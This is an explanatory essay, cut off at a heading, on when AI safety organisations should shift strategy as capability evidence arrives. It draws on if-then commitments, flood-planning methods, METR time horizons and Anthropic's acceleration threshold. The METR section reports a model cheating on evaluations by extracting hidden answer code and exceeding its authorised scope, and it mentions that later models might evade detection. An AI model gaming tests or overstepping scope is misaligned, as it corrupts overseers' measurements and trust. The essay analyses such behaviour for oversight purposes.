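# When to change AI safety strategy as evidence about timelines arrives

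## What is a trigger point for AI safety strategy?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, up to and including the loss of human control over it. Most people in the field, who work at charities, universities, government bodies and AI companies, plan around the arrival of AI that can do most of what skilled people do, but nobody knows when that will happen. A trigger point is an observed level of AI performance at which one of these organisations has decided in advance to change what it does. It might move money between programmes, stop hiring for slow projects, or begin asking governments for something new.

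A funder with $10 million can pay for doctoral training, which produces working researchers in about six years, or for emergency policy work, such as drafting rules that a government could adopt in a crisis, which takes about one year. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that training does three times as much good per dollar as policy work if it matures before very capable AI arrives, and that either is worth nothing if it matures too late. The funder sees a 10% chance that such AI arrives within a year and a 40% chance that it arrives within six. Training is then worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and policy work 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If news raises those probabilities to 20% and 80%, training falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and policy work to 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Policy work is now the better choice, even though neither programme's effectiveness has changed.

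If each programme has diminishing returns, she should not give all the money to the better one. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of the sum spent, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best ratio between the two budgets is then the square of the ratio between the two values. Before the news, that is (1.8 ÷ 0.9)² = 4, so she should put $8 million into training. Afterwards it is (0.6 ÷ 0.8)² = 0.5625, so she should put in $3.6 million, which is $4.4 million less.

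Real programmes differ in the same way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less in the 2027 world than in the other two, and so is backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to rise. Detailed plans that use only today's safety techniques are worth most in the 2027 world.

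The choice of strategy depends on how likely each timeline is and on how much good a group can do in it, which may differ between timelines. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more, whereas a later arrival gives money and knowledge time to compound. Forethought concludes in a research note that work against an AI takeover has the most effect if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Within that range, researchers who can start today have the most effect if automation comes early, and funders if it comes late, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Forethought describes the note as rough, and it relies on guesses about the value of whole futures, so its ranking of timelines deserves less trust than its method.

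The funder can do the urgent work now and leave some of the slow work for later, since there will be time for it if AI arrives late. But a doctorate begun in year five still takes six years, and Forethought accordingly denies that all long-timeline work can wait without loss. Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a toy model in which nearer AI means faster spending, but listed among its unrealistic simplifications the assumption that more money instantly buys more research. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, rejected blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. He would have people specialise, so that the community as a whole holds a portfolio. That settles how to divide the money under today's forecast, but not when to change the division.

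### The vocabulary

In AI safety, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability distribution rather than a date. The funder's 10% and 40% are two points on such a distribution. The stated level matters because people who argue about timelines are often talking about different things, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

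A capability milestone is a level of AI performance that an observer can check has been reached, such as a stated score on a stated set of tasks. "As clever as a person" is too vague to check. A signpost is any indicator that a group watches because it bears on whether the group's plan still makes sense, and a trigger is the value of the signpost at which a planned response begins. If a parent takes a child's temperature and rings the doctor at 39 degrees, the temperature is the signpost and 39 degrees is the trigger. Signposts do not have to concern capability. A safety group might watch legislation or AI companies' spending.

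The most important capability measure here is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledged its flaws in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

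The name "time horizon" is misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task is, in human working time, not how long an AI system can run unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

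Lead time is the time between deciding on a response and the response taking effect, and it determines how early a trigger must be set. Suppose the funder wants her policy work finished by the time the horizon reaches 800 hours, about five months of full-time human work. The policy work takes a year, and the horizon is doubling every four months. It will double three times in that year, so she has to start when it reaches 800 ÷ 2³ = 100 hours. The horizon will then be only an eighth of the length she is preparing for, and some of her colleagues will tell her she is overreacting.

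An if-then plan is a written plan that ties a trigger to a specific response. It needs an indicator, a threshold on that indicator, a response, a named person who must act, an estimate of the lead time, and a condition for reversing the response. People tend to forget the last three. If no particular person has to act, the threshold may be crossed without anyone responding. Without a condition for reversing, the response to a false alarm continues as if the alarm were real.

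### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

The template for trigger points comes from promises about AI models. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if necessary. Karnofsky has a stake in the idea. He helped METR develop it in 2023, and according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

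Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still of those would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky therefore proposes a tripwire capability, one that would call for strong safeguards because it could enable a catastrophe. In this example, the capability is coaching a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. As a rough threshold, his notes suggest a chance of success above 10% for a college-educated person with no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months.

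If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get a copy. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to give it to novices and see whether they succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky considers several substitutes. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would show where novices get stuck. The weakest substitutes are the tests that evaluators mostly use, such as written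 questions on chemistry and biology. These are cheap to run but much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, while a model that passes may or may not be close. The commitment can therefore include a buffer, with safeguards starting once tests suggest that the capability is near. Karnofsky expects that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability entirely.

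The scheme's appeal is political as much as technical. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same text, because the second person expects the agreement to require little beyond some testing. A developer can also work backwards from the tripwire to plan which safeguards it needs and by when.

However, that agreement is easy to give while the threshold is hypothetical. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines what a cautious person might have written in 2020 (for example, pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour) and argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, with no pause. This is weak evidence about real commitments, since nobody signed such a list in 2020 and the post's version was written in hindsight. But it does show how easily a threshold can be crossed without a response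 when no one has written it down. The post also concedes that nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate, so it defaults to a general pause.

Like the critics, Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation to follow. He also agrees with them that the format suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

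### A company's promise and a group's plan

The same six parts appear in Karnofsky's example and in a plan that the funder might write for herself, but they do different work.

| Part | Karnofsky's example | The funder's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests of how well a model can coach a novice | METR's 50% time horizon for the best public model |
| Threshold | Above a 10% chance of success, less a buffer | 100 hours |
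| Response | Safeguards on release and storage, or no release | Move $4.4 million from doctoral training to policy work |
| Person responsible | The developer, ideally with its board and outside auditors looking on | The programme director, within a month |
| Lead time | A roadmap, with delay to cover any shortfall | One year |
| Condition for reversing | An escape clause if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models | The horizon is still under 200 hours a year later |

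The developer controls the model it is measuring. If the model nears the tripwire before the safeguards are ready, the developer can hold it back and use the delay to finish them. The funder cannot stop AI from improving while she hires, so she has to set her trigger early enough to leave time for hiring.

For the developer, the tripwire capability is itself the hazard, so the commitment makes sense whatever anyone believes about timelines. The funder watches for a 100-hour time horizon, which is harmless in itself, because it should change her estimate of how many years remain. That inference can fail even when the measurement is sound, for example if models improve quickly on tidy test problems but lag on ordinary work. Her condition for reversing therefore depends on whether the trend has held. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached 800 hours by then, and a figure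 under 200 would mean that she had misread the evidence. Karnofsky's escape clause instead releases a developer because a competitor is behaving badly, even though this makes the developer's model no safer.

A developer that responds to a false alarm loses some months of revenue, while the funder loses a cohort of researchers who would have been at work six years later, and she cannot get them back after learning of the mistake.

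### Why the question presses in late 2026

Measured AI capabilities have risen quickly this year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's AI agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a group that uses this assessment as a signpost has to take much of it on trust.

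Others see slower progress at the same companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Before this autumn's reports came out, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. Lifland and colleagues think a similar milestone may arrive before 2028.

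A safety group cannot wait for these people to agree, and it would be rash to assume that any one of them is right. Mowshowitz, who thinks the AI Futures forecast is somewhat too aggressive, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends entirely on 2027 and has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

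## How do planners in other fields decide when to change course?

Military planners and flood engineers faced this problem before AI safety groups did. They had to commit money for decades at a time while experts disagreed and forecasts kept changing. Planners for the US Army and for Dutch water management each developed a method in which they first ask what would make their existing plan fail, and only then turn to the forecast.

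### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been extrapolating current trends to a single most likely future and planning for that. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) accept that this is reasonable in a stable world. But in very uncertain times, no single future is very likely, and a plan for just one may be badly wrong.

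Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the method's five steps using a dinner date. Someone plans a quiet Friday dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The first step is to list the plan's assumptions: both people are free, the patio has a table, the evening is warm, and the car starts.

Next the planner picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the period the plan covers. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing whatever the occasion, but it is very vulnerable for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

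The third step is to set signposts, which are signs that one of these assumptions may fail. If the Friday morning forecast is for rain in the evening, the planner can move the dinner from the patio to indoors. The fourth step is to find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table or having an unreliable car repaired. The fifth is to find hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail, such as asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car in case the planner's own doesn't start.

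Dewar's planner may also have assumed, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood. Unstated assumptions like this mattered a good deal in the Army's case. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues print nine as a sample, and of those they consider only the implicit ones arguably load-bearing. The doctrine's writers expected the Army to fight alongside other nations' forces, but its operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. They also took for granted that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle, and the doctrine was in serious trouble if that was wrong.

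The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues, who invented it, concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The suggestion startled the head of planning, who agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar counts this as a partial success because the company was unprepared but not entirely surprised. An equally fair reading is that the company found its weak assumption too late to do much about it.

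A funder who pays for doctoral training depends on the assumption that very capable AI is more than six years away. Forecasts differ so much that this assumption could clearly be wrong.

### Adaptation tipping points and pathways

A hedge protects a group's existing plan. But if conditions keep changing in one direction, some plans will eventually fail, and the planners will then need to know what to do next.

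When new national climate scenarios appeared in 2006, Dutch water authorities had to revise the strategic plans they had based on the old ones. Researchers then reversed the order of analysis, first asking under what conditions the current policy would stop meeting its objectives. They called those conditions an adaptation tipping point.

Suppose a dike fails once the sea has risen one metre. That is its tipping point, whether the sea gets there in 2080 or 2150. At the second stage, planners use climate scenarios to estimate how soon the sea might reach that level. New scenarios change the estimated date but not the tipping point. At the third stage, the planners ask which actions could take over from the dike, when each of those would fail, and which early choices would rule out later ones. A sequence of actions is a pathway, and the method is called dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

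One example of the method uses an invented river, the Waas, which carries most of a region's bulk goods. Dry spells leave the water too low for ships for 29 days in an average year. The planners set a target of less than 2% of the year, or about seven days. They simulate the river in 30 possible futures, ten each for an unchanged climate, moderate change and severe change. The current policy misses the target almost at once in all of them, so the region has to act now, and it has four options.

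| Action | How long it meets the target | What can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | A very short time | Small ships, or dredging on either scale |
| Small-scale dredging | Until late in the century if climate change is severe | Large-scale dredging, small ships, or medium-sized ships alongside the dredging |
| Large-scale dredging | The whole century, in all 30 futures | Nothing further needed |
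| Small ships | The whole century, in all 30 futures | Nothing further needed |

The developers prefer to begin with small-scale dredging, which is fairly cheap and leaves three later options open. They advise against starting with a permanent solution, because a new fleet of small ships would have a high upfront cost, large-scale dredging would do more than is needed yet, and either would commit the region to that choice. While the small-scale dredging goes on, the authorities would measure how often the river runs low and take inexpensive steps to keep the later options possible, such as finding places to put the extra soil.

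Every later switch has a decision node, the last moment at which the authorities can start on the new action and still have it working before the tipping point. They find it by counting back the lead time from the tipping point. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) point out in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* that the lead time depends on the starting position as well as the action. If the new action builds on the previous one, the decision can wait until close to the tipping point. If the authorities must first clear away what they built, they have to decide much earlier. They can still switch after missing the node, but they will fall short of their objectives until the new action takes effect.

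### Would the signal come in time?

The method fails if nobody notices that a tipping point is near. The Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood protection and fresh water, therefore assigned a Signal Group of ten experts to keep watch. Haasnoot and colleagues developed the monitoring system with this group. They wanted measurable signposts that give warning early enough and rarely raise a false alarm or miss a real tipping point. The signposts also had to be convincing to the people responsible and fit how they make decisions.

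The measurements that give the earliest notice of a change may not be the most persuasive. Flood damage gets attention, but serious floods are rare, and the damage depends on how much people have built as well as on the climate, so a trend takes a long time to show. Average river flow is less dramatic but a better guide, because it can be measured every year. For the same reason, the Signal Group watches global mean sea level as well as sea level along the Dutch coast, where local variation hides the trend for longer. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend combining measurements close to the cause of the change, for early notice, with measurements of harm, for persuasion.

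To find out how early the signals might come, they compared two sets of simulated time series, one for the present climate and one for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. Both sets included natural variation in the weather. At every time step, they applied a statistical test for a difference between the two climates and noted the p-value. A p-value of 5% means that an unchanged climate would produce a difference at least that large one time in twenty.

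They tried three signposts. The yearly maximum precipitation deficit, a measure of drought, gave a signal at the 5% level between about 2025 and 2035 in half of the warming series. Average river flow in the summer half-year gave one later, between about 2035 and 2045. Sea level gave the earliest signal, on average between 2018 and 2035.

So even in a drastic scenario, with signposts chosen for their clarity, the authorities might wait 25 years for one of these signals. That may be soon enough for a decision about water storage. But large flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to put in place, so if the signal came in 2045, they would not be ready until 2065 or later. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that the authorities may have to decide before any signal arrives when lead times are long and acting late would do great harm.

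They also propose different standards of evidence for different responses. A p-value under 5% would count as a strong signal, 5% to 15% as moderate, and 15% to 25% as weak. A weak signal may be enough for further research or preparation, while a large investment normally requires a strong one. The idea is sensible, but they wrongly equate a p-value of 5% with a 95% probability that conditions are changing. That probability also depends on how likely a change was before anyone looked at the data.

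The Delta Programme itself adopted a looser system, which defined a signal as an observed trend or a change in frequency, with no numerical threshold. When signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios allowed, the programme commissioned research but did not change its schedule. Some people it consulted doubted that it needed the system, since it already had scenarios and a review every six years.

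A signpost can also work as designed and still miss the danger. Researchers simulated the monitoring of the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam that should fail no more than once in 10,000 years. They treated a doubling of that risk as the tipping point. One candidate signpost tracked the rise in sea level, and it almost always detected the tipping point when the extra risk came from a faster rise. When the extra risk came from stronger storms, the readings looked almost the same as today's, so planners relying on that signpost alone would have been confident that the risk had not doubled when it had.

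### An early signal, a trigger and a threshold

New Zealand researchers distinguish three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about warnings. The adaptation threshold is the harmful state that a community wants to avoid, much like the Dutch tipping point. The trigger has to come early enough for the community to finish changing course before it reaches the threshold. The signal comes earlier still, when the community starts to plan and consult without yet committing to anything expensive.

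They defined the signal, trigger and threshold by the height of storm tides, which combine the ordinary tide with the surge from a storm. Each was the point at which the sea would start to reach a particular height five times in ten years. At present, the sea has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold's height in any year, a 5% chance of reaching the trigger's, and an 18% chance of reaching the signal's. Minor floods become common before major ones do, so a community can learn about major floods by counting minor ones.

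Across six tide gauges and three scenarios of sea-level rise, the median ten-year period began in 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold. The uncertainty around each date is wide enough for the trigger and threshold periods to overlap, even though they begin eleven years apart. The researchers were 80% confident that the signal would come before the threshold, but only 50% confident that the trigger would. They could have made the trigger safer by choosing a lower height, at the risk of setting it off decades too soon. They found no setting that avoided both triggering too late and triggering too soon, and concluded that communities should also watch social and financial signs, such as insurers withdrawing flood cover.

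The settings did not transfer to other coasts either, so the researchers had to choose new heights and counts for each type of coast. In Zanzibar, where tides dominate and extreme heights are only slightly above ordinary ones, the New Zealand signal was already occurring and left too little time before the threshold. In Galveston, Texas, where storm surges dominate, the New Zealand threshold was unlikely to arrive before 2200. The researchers also assumed that future storms would behave like past ones, because projections of future storms are still poor.

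### What monitoring has changed on the Thames

England's Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods, in 2012. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it monitors its indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The agency has kept to this schedule. Its first monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), covered ten indicators, including sea level. The second came in 2021, and in August 2026 the agency added a summary of the third to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its collection of documents on the plan.

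The first full review ended in 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results. Most concern the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that close across the river to keep high tides out of London.

| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
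| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose a long-term successor to the present barrier arrangements | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the successor in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier moved earlier because of sea level rise. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the barrier must close more often as the sea rises, and that if it closes more than about 50 times a year on average, it gets too little maintenance to stay reliable. Higher walls upstream would allow the barrier to stay open during more of the ordinary high tides. The agency simulated future closures and found that it would need those walls sooner.

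Accounts of the reason for the change differ slightly. In its press release, the Environment Agency cited accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), a London briefing, said that the sea was rising about as the plan had expected and gave more weight to the growing use of the barrier. Both can be right if the original planners had already allowed for some acceleration. Either way, the agency recalculated its dates using new measurements and new models, rather than responding to a gauge passing a preset level.

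The other two changes came from the agency underestimating how long its own side of the work would take, and had little to do with the sea. The successor to the present barrier still has to be working by 2070, but the agency now wants to choose it 30 years ahead instead of 20, to leave time for planning and approval before construction. After hearing from its partners, it has also at least doubled the time it allows for planning the downstream work.

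Better information didn't narrow the choice of a successor to the Thames Barrier. In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. Its later economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer than it had thought, so it has kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at Tilbury, and will reassess them by 2030.

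After eleven years, the agency had changed its timetable and judged that it was still on the right pathway. It has yet to face the expensive switch that the plan was made for. It also can't make every change alone. The agency was responsible for only 12% of more than 3,000 flood defences when the ten-year monitoring review came out, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) cites research suggesting that authorities often leave adaptation plans undone, or carry out only the smaller steps. The Thames plan is good evidence that an institution can keep monitoring for more than a decade, but it provides little evidence yet about whether the institution will act when acting is expensive.

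### What carries over to AI

The Dutch order of questions also works well for AI safety strategy. The funder's doctoral programme fails if very capable AI arrives before the students finish. That condition stays the same when forecasters revise their dates, so she doesn't need to rewrite her plan each time they do. She needs the forecasts to answer the second question, how soon the programme might fail.

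She can also borrow the practice of matching the response to the strength of the signal. A weak signal would justify drafting a policy programme and finding people who could run it, but she could wait for stronger evidence before transferring money. The Thames revisions give her reason to distrust her one-year estimate for policy work, particularly if the work needs other people's approval.

The statistical tests don't apply nearly as well to AI. Scientists have sea-level records for the Thames that go back over a century, and physical models of why the sea rises, whereas METR published its time horizon measure only in 2025. One could fit a curve to METR's results and generate artificial histories from it, as the Dutch researchers did for drought and river flow, but the forecasters disagree about whether that curve will continue. AI benchmarks also go out of date as models improve, and evaluators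 replace them. Hermans and colleagues report that frequent changes in monitoring requirements cause fatigue and cynicism among the people who supply and analyse the data.

Adaptive pathways are also harder to use in AI safety because they suit problems that change slowly compared with the time needed to put a response in place. The Environment Agency can take 30 years over a barrier because the sea rises by millimetres a year, and the New Zealand researchers can count floods over a decade. But the AI time horizon might double three times during the funder's one-year policy programme. A safety group will therefore have to act on weaker evidence than a flood authority would accept, or choose responses it can put in place much faster.

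Flood planners also cannot influence sea level, while a safety group may be trying to slow the progress it monitors. In Dewar's terms, the group can take shaping actions as well as hedge. But if it campaigns for slower development and its milestone then arrives late, it will have trouble telling whether the campaign worked or the forecast was wrong.

Finally, AI developers have an interest in their models' scores, and they can choose what to train a model on, which results to publish and how much to show an outside evaluator. Dutch planners don't face this problem when they measure sea level. The Army's method is a better guide here than the Dutch one, since RAND designed it for planners with enemies. Dewar and colleagues say the main difficulty in defining a signpost is making sure that it is unambiguous and that nobody has arranged it to mislead.

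People who aren't adversaries can distort a threshold too. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain cost. Its engineers only wanted to avoid delays in repairs, so they began ordering the parts separately to keep each order under the limit. The company ended up paying more. A developer that has promised to hold back any model above a stated score would have far more money at stake than those engineers did.

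## What makes a capability milestone a good trigger?

The funder in the opening example plans to move her money when METR's time horizon reaches 100 hours. Whether that is a good trigger depends on six properties.

Above all, the milestone has to track how soon very capable AI will arrive, because her plan depends on that. A chess rating would be useless to her, however accurate. People who disagree about AI should also be able to read the same result and agree on whether a model has reached the milestone. Otherwise the argument she meant to settle in advance will start again when the result comes out. Models have to reach the milestone early enough to leave her the year that policy work takes. The test must include tasks that models at the trigger level still fail. Without them it saturates: the best models all score near the top and nobody can tell them apart. Neither a developer nor a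 model should be able to raise the score unless the model gains the ability being tested. Whoever takes the measurement should have no stake in the result.

No indicator in use has all six properties, partly because the properties conflict. The figures closest to what the funder cares about come from inside AI companies, which have the largest stake in what those figures show. And the earlier models reach a milestone, the further it is from the event she fears and the more she has to assume to connect the two.

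### Turning a worry into a test

AI companies worded their first capability thresholds vaguely. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes three of them. Google's applied to a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats. OpenAI's required "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's applied if access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Two careful evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it met any of these thresholds. That did little harm while models failed even the easy tests, but once models pass them, the verdict depends on how evaluators interpret words like "significantly".

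Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, Karnofsky turns the worry that AI could sway elections into the claim that AI dramatically increases the number of people who change their vote per dollar spent. Researchers have already estimated the effects of television adverts and canvassing, which provides a baseline. For the limit eval, professional persuaders would design the best AI campaign they could. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or a traditional one and compare how many reported changing their minds. Karnofsky offers illustrative figures for what counts as "dramatically", which each group can adjust to its own tolerance for risk.

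Evaluators can also use the limit eval to judge tests that are easier to run. If a model must be able to pass one of these tests in order to pass the limit eval, then failing that test is good evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then act as though the model probably has it. A rule like this would be useful for any trigger, because it settles in advance what to do when no remaining test can rule the capability out.

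His list has six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automated AI research. He chose capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, would need difficult safeguards, and could do enormous damage without them. As a rough guide, he took enormous damage to mean a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. He admits that no in-depth public analysis yet supported the damage estimates. The funder should adopt his demand that a threshold be worded precisely enough to guide whoever designs the test, though she doesn't need his criteria about damage.

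### A threshold with a number in it

Karnofsky's tripwire for automated AI research is crossed when either AI can do everything that a top company's main research teams do, at similar cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically compared with 2022–2024. Anthropic has a threshold of the second kind. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it is crossed when the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Although this threshold specifies what to measure and by how much it must increase, people have spent the autumn arguing about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

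In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less firm, according to a consultant's commentary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

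METR then published its own measurement in November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on the company's internal benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Whether the company has reached its threshold of two is unclear because the threshold doesn't specify which statistic to use. The central estimate is below two, but the interval includes it. The rate is lower if only the AI's own contribution counts. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a rate of roughly 1.7. METR's Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold.

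The multiple also depends on which models are counted. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump this year and no change in the underlying rate. METR also warns that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. A usable threshold on the pace of progress therefore has to specify the multiple, the models, the baseline years and the required degree of confidence.

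### METR's time horizon

The funder's own signpost avoids some of these problems because METR publishes its method and applies it to many companies' models. But the signpost has difficulties at the level she cares about.

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The funder had set her trigger at six times that length.

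In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, along with some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Timing several professionals on a 100-hour task is expensive. Where METR has to estimate a task's length instead, its scale is least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for a trigger.

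Cheating is a separate difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

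| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The 100-hour trigger fires only under the third treatment. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts avoids both errors but leaves no data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

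The problem had already appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the model's time horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with the gaming counted. The problem may since have eased. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and METR had warned in June that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection.

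METR has no product to sell, so it is more independent than a developer, but it relies on developers for early access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review checked for confidential material and changed no conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

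### How far to trust the hours

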